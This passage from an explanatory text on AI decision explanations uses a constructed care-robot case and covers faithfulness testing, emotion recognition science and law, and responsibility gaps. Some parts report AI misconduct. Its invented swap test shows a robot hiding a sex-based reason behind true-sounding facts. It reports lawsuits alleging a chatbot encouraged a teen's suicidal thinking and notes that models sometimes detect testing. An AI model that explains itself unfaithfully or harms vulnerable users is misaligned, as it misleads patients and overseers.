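An explanation can be faithful and still serve some people worse than others. Veldanda's experiment compared pairs of cases that were identical except for a sign of the person's sex, race, age or religion, usually a name. The explanations within a pair differed in length by about 30 words on average, though the median was 13.5. These differences were almost six times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. The explanations also differed in tone, caution and reading difficulty.

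Veldanda reports that all the differences were statistically significant, but the test was weak. It checked whether the typical size of the differences, ignoring their direction, was above zero, so almost any variation in wording would pass. To show that the group matters, the differences between groups have to be larger than those between two people in the same group, such as two women with different names.

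The experiment can't reveal hidden reasons either, since the prompt fixed every decision in advance. But it does give the care company a reason to check whether the robot's explanations are shorter or harder to read for some patients. Veldanda found that instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations, had no significant effect on differences of style, so a line in the robot's instructions may not be enough to correct them.

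### A swap test for the care robot

In this constructed example, the robot's language model gave the patient this reason for the 8.10 call: "I called because a second missed dose could have started to harm you by 10 o'clock, and the nurse needs forty minutes to reach you." The care company can test this explanation by changing one fact at a time and letting the model decide again.

The company first needs a copy of the exact version of the model and of everything it received at 8.10, including its instructions, the medication log and the patient's words. It disconnects this copy from the telephone before running the test, so that no nurse is sent out. The input should otherwise look as it does in normal use, because models occasionally notice that they are being tested. Mayne and colleagues found clear signs of this in only six of more than 145,000 explanations.

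Before running the test, the tester writes down what should happen if the stated reason is the real one, because it is too easy to find an excuse for any result afterwards. Changes that remove the danger or the hurry should stop the call, while changes to details the explanation doesn't rely on should make no difference. The tester then runs each version 50 times, since the model's answers may vary. The results below are invented.

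| Version of the case | Expected if the reason is faithful | Calls in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Call | 47 |
| The log shows that she took last night's tablet | Wait | 4 |
| The doctor's limit is twenty hours, so it runs out at 4 p.m. | Wait | 6 |
| The nurse is five minutes away | Wait, at least at first | 11 |
| She refuses angrily instead of calmly | Call | 46 |
| The patient is a man | Call | 22 |

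The first four changes came out as expected, but the last did not. The missed dose, the time limit and the nurse's journey therefore did affect the decision. With 50 runs, a difference of two or three calls could easily be chance, but a drop from 47 to 22 could not. The robot was much more likely to override the patient because she is a woman. Its explanation left this out, so it was unfaithful even though every fact in it was true.

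The tester should check that each changed version of a case is still possible. If a man's record contains a hysterectomy, for example, the model may react to the contradiction. Changing two facts together in some versions can also help, because sex might matter only when the patient is angry. If time is short, the company can start with the cases in which the model reports low confidence. Among the commercial models that Mayne and colleagues tested, explanations helped predictors more when the model had reported high confidence.

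If the test fails, the company should not give the patient the model's message as the reason for the call. It should tell her and the auditor what the test found, and then look for the fault. Removing her sex from the input may not be enough if her name or medical history still reveals it, so the company would have to run the test again. It could also use an explicit rule to decide whether to call, and use the language model only for conversation.

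The company needs more than one case to test whether the robot's explanations are generally reliable. It can take 100 pairs of similar cases from its records and calculate the NSG, with a second model or a member of staff as the predictor. It should repeat the calculation with explanations written by an unrelated model, to see how much the robot's own explanations add. It should also read every case in which the predictor was right without the explanation and wrong with it, because a few explanations can mislead someone badly even when the average is good.

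If the whole test had gone as expected, the company could tell the patient, "We ran this morning's decision again with last night's tablet marked as taken, and in nearly every run the robot waited." This would be more useful than the model's own assurance, but it would hold only for the facts the company had changed and the version of the model it had tested. The company has to run the test again when the supplier replaces the model.

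## Recognising the listener's emotional state

When the care robot explains why it called the nurse, the patient may be furious, frightened or tired, and her state can affect how much of the explanation she takes in. Some developers therefore want the robot to detect that state. Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from her face, voice, body signals or words, because a machine cannot measure the feeling itself.

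### Categories, valence and arousal

The developer first has to choose what the system will report. A category system picks a word from a list, often the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman called basic: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. A dimensional system reports two numbers, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Boredom, for example, is mildly unpleasant and low in arousal, while panic is very unpleasant and high in arousal.

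Categories are easier to act on, but they reduce a mixed state to one word. The two scales avoid this but can fail to separate emotions that call for different replies. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and high in arousal. A reading of −0.7 for valence and +0.8 for arousal (on scales from −1 to +1) suggests that the patient is agitated and unhappy, but doesn't show whether she is angry with the robot or afraid of what the missed tablets might do to her.

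Most emotion recognition systems learn from labelled examples. The labels may come from actors told to look angry, from annotators who guessed what a stranger felt, or from people who reported their own feelings. If annotators supplied the labels, a system with 90% accuracy agrees with their guesses 90% of the time, and those guesses may be wrong.

### From signal to label

Facial expression software finds the face in the camera image, locates points such as the corners of the mouth and eyes, and corrects for the angle of the head. One method then measures individual movements using the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system numbers each visible movement. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A classifier then labels combinations of movements, so 6 and 12 together count as happiness.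 Many newer neural networks label the image directly, which makes their errors harder to trace. Parkinson's disease can make a face nearly still, so a system trained on healthy adults may label an upset patient as calm.

To detect emotion from the voice, software splits the recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second and measures pitch, loudness and tone quality in each. It summarises these measurements and the speed of speech over a sentence, and a trained model uses the summary to assign an emotion label. Arousal tends to be easier to detect from the voice than valence, because people speak loudly and at a high pitch in both delight and rage, though people who are hard of hearing may also speak loudly whatever their emotional state.

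A wristband can measure the time between heartbeats and small changes in skin conductance caused by sweat. Software removes errors caused by movement, compares the readings with the wearer's resting values, and estimates arousal. Climbing stairs affects the readings much as alarm does, and some heart medicines slow the pulse, which matters for this patient. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel et al., 2018) pooled 202 studies and did not find a distinct bodily pattern for each category of emotion.

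The robot gets the listener's words from a keyboard or from speech recognition. The simplest programs look up each word in a list of emotional scores, and may count "I'm not upset" as a sign of distress. Trained classifiers and language models use the whole sentence and often the conversation before it. Words can show what a feeling is about, which is a great advantage over other channels such as heart rate. For example, "I'm angry that you told him" identifies the grievance. But people can hide their feelings with polite words.

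Some systems combine several signals, which helps when one is noisy. But when a patient says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, the developer still has to decide which signal counts for more.

### The dispute over facial expressions

Pereira and Rodrigues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights*, report that most emotion recognition systems rely on Ekman's universal hypothesis that people everywhere express the six basic emotions with the same biologically determined facial movements, and recognise these emotions in others. If this is right, a program could treat a smile as happiness and a frown as anger.

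Ekman and Friesen's best-known evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had seen few Western faces or films. In a study published in 1971, the researchers told participants short stories, such as one about a person whose child had died, and asked them to choose the matching face from a few photographs. The Fore mostly chose the faces that Americans would have chosen, but did not reliably distinguish fear from surprise.

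The main challenge is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues who had not all shared the same view of emotion. They asked how well a facial movement indicates a feeling, using four criteria:

- Reliability: how often do people make the expected face when they have the emotion?
- Specificity: how rarely do they make that face when they don't have it?
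- Generalisability: do the results hold across situations, cultures and kinds of people?
- Validity: is there independent evidence that the person really had the emotion?

Researchers have found that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer the feeling from the face. According to Barrett's summary of the data, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. A system that treated scowls as anger would therefore miss most anger and raise many false alarms.

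The review also criticised the methods behind the older findings. Participants who choose from a short list of emotions or photographs can reach the expected answer by elimination, and agreement falls when they describe faces in their own words. Later fieldwork also found more variation. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, tended to see a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Westerners call it fearful.

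Defenders of the basic-emotion view, such as Ekman, have long replied that every culture has "display rules" about when to show a feeling, so an angry person with a blank face may be suppressing a scowl. This could save the theory, but it does not help a machine, because the machine can see only the blank face.

Alan Cowen and colleagues gave a different reply in *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal in 2019. They argued that the debate had focused too much on six stereotyped faces. In their view, people reliably distinguish dozens of emotions in faces, bodies and voices, and the basic six and the two scales of valence and arousal each capture only a fraction of that range. In 2021, Cowen and another group used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression went with particular contexts, such as weddings or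 sport, and that 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions.

That is strong evidence that facial movements are not arbitrary. But the study linked expressions to contexts and did not ask the people in the videos what they felt. A wedding guest may smile while feeling miserable. Barrett's criticism therefore still applies to a robot that has to judge how one patient feels at a particular moment. Her opponents don't defend a fixed mapping from six expressions to six emotions either, so a developer can reject such a mapping without settling the dispute.

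### What emotion tests of AI models measure

Language models do well on written emotion tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, gave six models five tests developed for people. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. The tests use multiple-choice questions about, for example, what a person in a described situation most likely feels or what would best help them. Theory or expert judgement determines the correct answers.

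Results for images and video depend heavily on the material. Nelson and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose models on photographs of actors posing emotions. GPT-4o and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 matched or exceeded human performance overall, but the models often misread fear. *MME-Emotion* (2025) tested 20 models that can process video on more than 6,000 clips, and the best recognised the emotion correctly only 39.3% of the time. These results are not directly comparable with those from the written tests, because the tasks and the number of possible answers differ. Developers have since replaced many of the models.

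The three tests also measure different abilities. The photographs test whether a model can recognise a posed expression. The written tests measure whether it knows what people typically feel in a clearly described situation. Neither requires the model to work out what a particular person feels when nobody has described her situation. Video comes closer, but observers usually still supply the answer key.

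Recognising an expression means identifying, for example, that the patient has lowered her brows. Knowing what she feels means having good grounds to believe that she is angry, and ideally that she is angry because the nurse now knows about her dizziness. Feeling with her would mean that her anger or fear caused the robot to have a feeling of its own. A high test score is not evidence that this happens, so the robot should not tell her "I feel terrible for you", but it can truthfully say "You told me you're angry that I called him."

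### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices list faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats, brain signals and the way someone types as sources of biometric data. Under the guidelines, emotion recognition does not include analysing written text or detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also does not include merely observing that someone is smiling or has raised her voice, but it does include concluding from the smile that she is happy. The Act therefore separates expressions from feelings, much as Barrett's review does.

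Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers justified the ban by the imbalance of power in those settings and by doubts about the science. The recital explaining the ban lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the review's criteria, as shortcomings of these systems.

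The Commission reads "workplace" broadly to include shops, cars and temporary work sites, and the ban also protects job applicants. The ban stops a call centre from using webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not from tracking its customers' anger. A university may not use software to infer whether students are interested. A language app that reads emotions is permitted if someone uses it privately, but not if a school requires it.

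The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices with the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. An employer can't rely on the medical exception to detect burnout or monitor general stress. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Even when an exception applies, the system must be strictly necessary, there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose, and the employer may not use the data for any other purpose.

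The ban may not cover intentions. The Commission's guidelines treat the inference of emotions and intentions alike, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. An employer might argue that the ban doesn't cover software that predicts from an employee's voice whether she plans to resign. The argument could succeed because the guidelines do not bind the courts, but building a product on it would be risky.

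The ban does not cover police work with the public. An article in EUobserver criticises the same gap for border management, healthcare and public services. The Act classifies emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" from someone's gait, movements and face. The Commission treats this as inferring anger, so it is high-risk but not prohibited. If a police force used the same cameras to monitor its officers' moods, the workplace ban would apply.

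Under the draft guidelines, a smartwatch is also high-risk if it infers its wearer's mood from her heart rate or voice, even if only she sees the result. A companion program that works only with language is not specifically on the high-risk list, but it may be high-risk if its developer intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

These rules start on different dates, which may explain why press accounts disagree. The European Commission's *AI Act* page confirms that the ban took effect in February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later amended the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this amendment postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as emotion recognition by 16 months but withdrew nothing already in force. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that an emotion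 recognition system is operating on them comes from Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). Article 50 exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, so the police may not always have to tell people.

### California's law on emotion-reading tools at work

California's governor signed the bill into law on 30 September 2026 as Chapter 853 of that year's statutes, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from the employee's nervous system. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce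 it, with a penalty of up to $500 for each violation.

The law is broader than the EU ban in one respect. It covers tools that collect employees' communications as well as their biometric data, so it appears to prohibit software that infers an employee's mood from her emails. The EU ban does not cover such software if it analyses only the text.

The safety exception may be broader too. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool did not use AI to infer emotional states. The final text says only that the section does not prohibit an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". An employer could argue that this permits emotion recognition for any safety purpose, and it is unclear how narrowly a court would read it. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that earlier versions also restricted inferences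 from an employee's gait, which the final law does not mention.

### Which signals the care robot may use

The patient is at home and does not work for the care company, so neither ban protects her. But the nurse is at work while he is in her home. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so a robot in the EU is probably not allowed to infer his emotions there. A robot that reads every face in the room would infer them. The company therefore has to ensure that any emotion recognition excludes him, and the easiest way to do that is to use a robot without emotion recognition.

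The table gives cautious defaults. The company should still have a lawyer check the particular product.

| Signal | Sensible use | Use to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Her words | Respond to what she says she feels and why | Guessing at hidden feelings from her choice of words |
| Her voice | Notice that she is speaking more loudly than usual, and ask about it | Labelling her angry or afraid from her tone |
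| Her face | Find out whether she is turned towards the robot, if she has agreed to a camera | Labelling her emotions |
| Her heart rate | Detect a medical problem, if her doctor has asked for this and the device is approved for it | Inferring fear or distress |

Whether using a sensor counts as emotion recognition under the legal definition depends on the purpose. Using her heart rate to infer fear counts, but using it to detect illness does not. If the robot transcribes the speech its microphone picks up and responds only to the words, the system seems to fall outside the definition, though the guidelines discuss written text, not transcribed speech.

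### Asking instead of inferring

Often the robot can ask the patient how she feels. A question such as "Is something about this upsetting you?" lets her explain what the feeling is about, correct the robot if it has misunderstood, or keep her feelings to herself. When she can answer, the robot usually has no better evidence than what she says, though it won't always be accurate. She may say she is fine out of politeness, or be unable to answer after a stroke, and then a nurse or someone who knows her well can help.

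A calculation with invented figures shows why the robot should not rely on an emotion detector instead. Suppose the robot has 1,000 conversations with patients, and the patient is seriously distressed in 50 of them. The detector identifies the distress in 80% of those 50, but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 950.

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
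| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

When the alarm sounds, the chance that the patient is distressed is 40 / 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alarms are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 895 of the 1,000 conversations, because so few patients are distressed.

Now suppose that after each alarm the robot asks the patient whether they are upset. If 36 of the 40 distressed patients say yes, and so do 5 of the other 95, then 36 of the 41 yes answers are right, or about 88%. But the 4 distressed patients who deny being upset are now missed too, in addition to the 10 the detector missed.

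The result depends on how common distress is. If half of all patients are distressed after the robot has overridden their wishes, the same detector gives 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, so about 89% of its alarms are correct. But the company hardly needs a detector then, because any patient in this situation may be upset and the robot can ask.

An uncertain reading can do damage if it affects the decision to call. One version of the medication robot's principle lets it challenge a refusal based on irrational fear. If a detector with these error rates wrongly detected fear, the robot might override a calm, well-informed refusal.

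The care company can avoid this with the following procedure:

1. Before the robot enters her home, tell the patient which signals it uses and for what purpose, and let her refuse any that her care does not require.
2. During a conversation, start from what she says and what has just happened. After a call against her wish, the robot can ask how she feels about it without any reading of her face or voice.
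3. If a signal suggests distress, describe only what the robot observed, and ask. For example: "You're speaking more loudly than usual. Is something wrong, or would it help if I spoke up?"
4. If she does not answer, use the reading only for steps that do no harm if it is wrong, such as pausing or offering to explain later.
5. Never use the reading as evidence that she lacks mental capacity, or as a reason to override her refusal. If she describes a danger or has symptoms, respond to those directly.
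6. In the log, record "spoke more loudly than usual" and her reply, not "was angry". Keep the entry only as long as her care or an audit requires it.

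## Explaining a decision to someone who is upset

Suppose the robot asks the patient how she feels about the call to the nurse, and she says she is furious. Her anger might keep her from understanding the explanation. Or she might understand it and be angry because she thinks the robot betrayed her. A clearer explanation helps only in the first case, so the robot has to find out which case applies.

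### What emotion does to understanding

Researchers at Bielefeld University in Germany tested whether emotion affects what people take from an explanation. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiment with explainable AI (XAI). Twenty-four students answered ten questions about themselves, on subjects such as health and politics. Fifteen then spent five minutes reliving a frightening memory, and nine a happy one. A virtual robot called Flobi used the students' answers to estimate how willing they were to take risks in a lottery, and explained how each answer had affected the estimate. Afterwards the students listed the factors they remembered and indicated whether each had raised or lowered their estimate.

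The fearful and happy students remembered about the same number of factors. However, a programming error made Flobi explain one factor, attitude towards the future, wrongly to most of the students. Later, 80% of the fearful students gave the answer that matched Flobi's explanation, compared with 44% of the happy ones. Richter and colleagues had expected fear to make people more suspicious.

Those percentages come from small groups, 12 of 15 students and 4 of 9. If emotion made no difference, a gap this large in the same direction would still appear in about one in eleven such experiments. The test also asked how the system had used the factor, so a student who remembered Flobi's claim but thought it was nonsense would count as having accepted it. Across all ten factors, the induced emotion had no statistically significant effect on understanding (p = 0.074).

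A larger version of *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions*, presented in October 2025, analysed 43 people, who may include the first 24. The gap shrank to 80% against 57%, and the overall effect of the induced emotion was weaker (p = 0.171). Emotion made a difference only for explanations that people thought were wrong, which the fearful group understood less well. This is hard to reconcile with the fearful group's greater agreement with Flobi on the faulty factor, so neither version shows that fear makes people gullible. The happy group reported feeling calmer than the fearful group, but not better, so the comparison is mainly between calm and aroused people.

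In both versions, people understood a factor less well if their arousal had jumped while Flobi was explaining it. In the larger one, each additional jump was associated with about 27% lower odds of a correct answer. The cause is uncertain, since a confusing explanation could both agitate people and reduce their understanding. The software also estimated arousal from people's faces, so the estimates have the weaknesses of that method.

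### Following advice without understanding it

Arousal also seems to affect whether people follow advice. In *Human Emotions in AI Explanations*, Thommes, Lammert and colleagues (2024) found that calm people followed a system's advice without an explanation, while highly aroused people responded best to advice with a "guided" explanation, which gives only the three most important factors (Lammert, 2025, *Human Factors in XAI*). How pleasant people's feelings were made no similar difference.

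Lammert later made participants angry before they received advice. They relied on the advice more if it came with an explanation, and seemed to rely on it even more if they had also read an instruction to stay neutral. But the Bielefeld group says the same study changed people's emotions without removing the bias from their decisions. Relying more on advice doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement, and Lammert warns that overreliance could lead to errors in clinical care.

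In a more recent experiment with 73 people, however, those with high or low arousal were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations than those with moderate arousal, according to Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure*, a press release on a 2026 conference paper. The researchers suggest that moderately aroused people examine them more critically. A follow-on project at the university, due to run until June 2029, aims to build a system that can explain things to people who are too aroused or not aroused enough.

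All these experiments used artificial tasks, and no robot had just overridden the participants' wishes. Still, they give the care company a reason to keep the first explanation to two or three facts and offer the rest later. They also suggest that the company should not treat an agitated patient's "all right, then" as proof that she understood or agreed. She should leave decisions that can wait, such as whether to change the robot's rules, for another day.

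### Arousal, understanding and agreement

Schütze, Richter and Wrede (2025), in *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model*, turn the Bielefeld findings into a three-stage procedure. It builds on research into how people in conversation check that they have understood each other before they move on. The system explains one factor at a time and works through these stages:

1. **Arousal.** While it explains the factor, the system monitors the listener's face and heart rate for a sudden change, which might indicate surprise or irritation. If it detects none, it goes on to the next factor.
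2. **Understanding.** If it detects a change, it asks whether the listener sees a problem with the explanation. A language model then conducts a short conversation, in which it can repeat the point, rephrase it, contrast it with something else or shift the focus.
3. **Agreement.** Once the listener understands, the system asks whether she has strong reservations about the factor. If she does, it can show her what the result would have been without it.

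The listener makes the final decision. Schütze and colleagues don't want the system to talk her into agreeing, because her objection may be right. For example, the system might use outdated data to rate a woman as cautious, partly because of her sex. She could fully understand how it reached that rating and still want to see the estimate without her sex as a factor.

The most useful part of the model is that it separates understanding from agreement. A system that treats every objection as a misunderstanding will keep explaining to someone who understood the first time. The first stage is the weakest part, because a listener who misunderstands but stays calm never gets a clarification. A false alarm does less harm, since it only leads to an unnecessary question. Schütze and colleagues had not yet tested the model with users.

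The care robot can keep the second and third stages without monitoring the patient's face or pulse. It can ask her after each important point whether anything is unclear or wrong, even if she seems calm.

### Feelings that signal a need for explanation

Emotions can also be a sign that someone wants an explanation. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, asked 66 people about recent times when they had needed one from software they used, and how they had felt. Participants mentioned annoyance 47 times, anger 34 times, concern 30 times, feeling overwhelmed 18 times and curiosity 15 times. They reported a negative emotion in more than 60% of cases.

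These are people's memories of ordinary software, and nobody has tested how well the signs work in practice. People who need an explanation are often annoyed, but someone may be annoyed for an unrelated reason. The catalogue also lists behaviour, such as clicking back and forth through menus, but only one of the 11 needs about privacy and security came with a behaviour that software could have recognised. The patient's main complaint is about privacy, so the robot might easily miss it if it waited for her to show signs of confusion.

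Deters and colleagues point out that people tend to accept any explanation they are offered, because doing so seems to have no downside. It is therefore better to ask "What bothers you about the decision?" than "Would you like an explanation?"

### Sympathy from a machine

Jin et al. distinguish rational explanations, which give causes in neutral language, from affective ones, which add reassurance or sympathy. They note that affective explanations can build trust but do not suit every situation.

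Language models are good at writing sympathetic replies. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 participants in four experiments read short accounts of good and bad experiences and compared replies written by a GPT-4 model and by humans. They rated the model's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line volunteers and labels showed who had written each one. But the participants were judging replies to other people's experiences. The volunteers also normally help people by telephone, so a single written reply did not test much of their skill.

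People still tend to prefer a human when they can choose. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether each reply came from a human or an AI. In the first study, 152 people imagined painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Across four studies, participants chose human replies more often but rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human ones. People who picked the AI may have been more open to it, so the ratings do not show how everyone else would have felt about its replies.

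People's beliefs about who wrote a reply also affect how they rate it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared replies by a chatbot and by physicians on an online forum. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. Readers rated any reply higher if they believed a physician had written it, and they gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies falsely presented as a physician's. A company that cared only about ratings would therefore have a reason to lie about who wrote its replies.

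Supporters of machine sympathy argue that it can help people who would otherwise get none. Wenger and colleagues describe the view that what matters is whether the recipient feels heard, and that a machine doesn't tire and is available anywhere. People may also tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell another person. Critics reply that it is deceptive for a machine to express concern it doesn't feel. The care robot avoids the clearest form of deception as long as it doesn't claim to share the patient's anger.

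People can become dependent on a chatbot even when its wording is honest. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but a care company should still not design a robot to become a patient's main companion.

When a machine explains its own decision, the most serious risk seems to be that it will steer the person's reaction. *Managing Anger* (2026) is about using AI to help people with reappraisal, which means changing an emotion by changing how one thinks about the situation. This might help someone brooding over a rude driver. But if the robot persuades the patient to see the call as a sign of how much everyone cares, it may talk her out of a justified complaint. The care company could test for this by giving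 some patients a plain explanation and others a sympathetic one. If sympathy reduces complaints without improving understanding, it probably benefits the company more than the patients.

### When a user is in crisis

Some people tell a chatbot that they want to die. The chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information but continue the conversation, refer the user to a crisis line, bring in a person, or alert someone against the user's wishes. Each choice is an ethical decision. A refusal may protect the user, but if it ends the conversation, someone who has nobody else to talk to may feel rejected. Alerting a parent may save a teenager's life, or expose him to a parent he fears.

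Several families have sued over such conversations. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that failed to protect him. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

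In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, the repeated referrals did not protect him. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over deaths. The Raine case had not reached trial by the start of 2026.

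OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The next month it introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and began routing some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week, and even a rare mistake could affect many of them.

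Governments have begun to regulate these decisions. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. That month the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing their humanlike custom agents (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*).

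A December 2025 draft of the Chinese rules went further than a referral: if a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have had to take over the conversation, and the provider would have had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship. Providers have to follow the final text, which may differ from the draft. A duty to alert someone creates the same conflict between safety and privacy as the care robot's call.

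A system that declines or redirects should explain what it will not do, why, and what happens next. It might say, "I won't help with that, because you could get hurt. I'd like you to talk to someone now, and I can help you reach them." If it is going to alert another person, it should normally tell the user, unless this would increase the danger. It should never promise more secrecy than the company's rules allow. The message should be short, since someone in crisis may take in even less than an angry patient.

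### The robot and its angry patient

In this constructed conversation, the patient is angry but not in immediate danger. The nurse is on his way.

"You went behind my back," she says. The robot answers, "You asked me not to call the nurse, and I called him. You have reason to be angry about that." It says what it did before defending anything. It doesn't claim to feel bad or ask her to calm down.

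"Then why did you do it?" she asks. "I had no record of last night's tablet, and you refused this morning's," the robot says. "Your doctor's time limit runs out at 10 o'clock." The robot gives her only the facts that mattered most and leaves the full account for later. It then asks, "Is any of that unclear, or wrong?" The question covers both understanding and agreement, so she can object without hearing the explanation again.

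"It's wrong. I took last night's tablet. It was in the old packet." The robot replies, "I didn't know that. If I had, I would have waited this morning. May I tell the nurse, so that he can decide whether he still needs to come?" To say truthfully that it would have waited, the robot must follow an explicit rule, or the company must have tested what it does when the facts change in this way. This time it asks before passing anything on, and it does not cancel the visit, because it cannot check the packet and she has still missed this morning's dose.

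"Tell him," she says. "But I'm still going to complain about you." "You can," says the robot. "The person at the care company responsible for this decision is listed on your screen, and I can ring her for you now." The robot does not try to change her mind, because a mistake about the tablet would not make her complaint about privacy less reasonable.

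## Working out who is morally responsible

The robot has told the patient whom to complain to. That person has to answer her but may not deserve blame for the call, and perhaps nobody does. The question of blame is harder to avoid when someone is seriously harmed. Suppose that a month later the patient refuses her medicine twice, the robot does not call the nurse, and the patient ends up in hospital. Her daughter asks whose fault it was.

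### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually start from the conditions of control and knowledge that Aristotle set out in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Control requires that an act originates in the person and that she does it voluntarily, and knowledge requires that she is aware of what she is doing. A driver who hits a cyclist meets neither condition if a sudden stroke made her swerve, but meets both if she chose to text at the wheel and knew the danger.

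Responsibility for harm caused by ordinary machines is usually easy to assign. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that a manufacturer passes control of a machine to the user by describing in the operating manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

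Manufacturers have less control over systems that learn. The software that runs the lifts in an office tower may learn to keep some of them waiting at a floor hosting a conference, then change back a week later. It learns by trial and error, so it cannot avoid mistakes. In one of Matthias's cases, an executive misses an important meeting because such a system leaves him waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

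People who use or develop learning systems can also lack the knowledge that moral responsibility requires. Aristotle says a person can be ignorant of the instrument she is using, and Coeckelbergh applies this to people who use opaque models, as in his example of a judge who gets a risk score without an explanation. Developers may not know how others will use their work. For example, the police might use face recognition software developed for medicine.

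When many people contribute to a system, there may be no single person with enough control or knowledge to be held responsible for what it does. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person using the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator among those possibly responsible. He adds a problem of "many things", since a failure can start in a faulty sensor or in the connection between two parts. People may also contribute years apart, and some have an interest in playing down their role. After a failure, people expect an account of what happened, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, complexity makes it harder to say who was responsible.

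### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias concludes that there are harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular actions, because it changes its own rules while it operates.
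3. Its operators often cannot supervise it, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

Matthias does not think society will give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same tasks. He therefore wants moral and legal ways of dealing with the responsibility gap.

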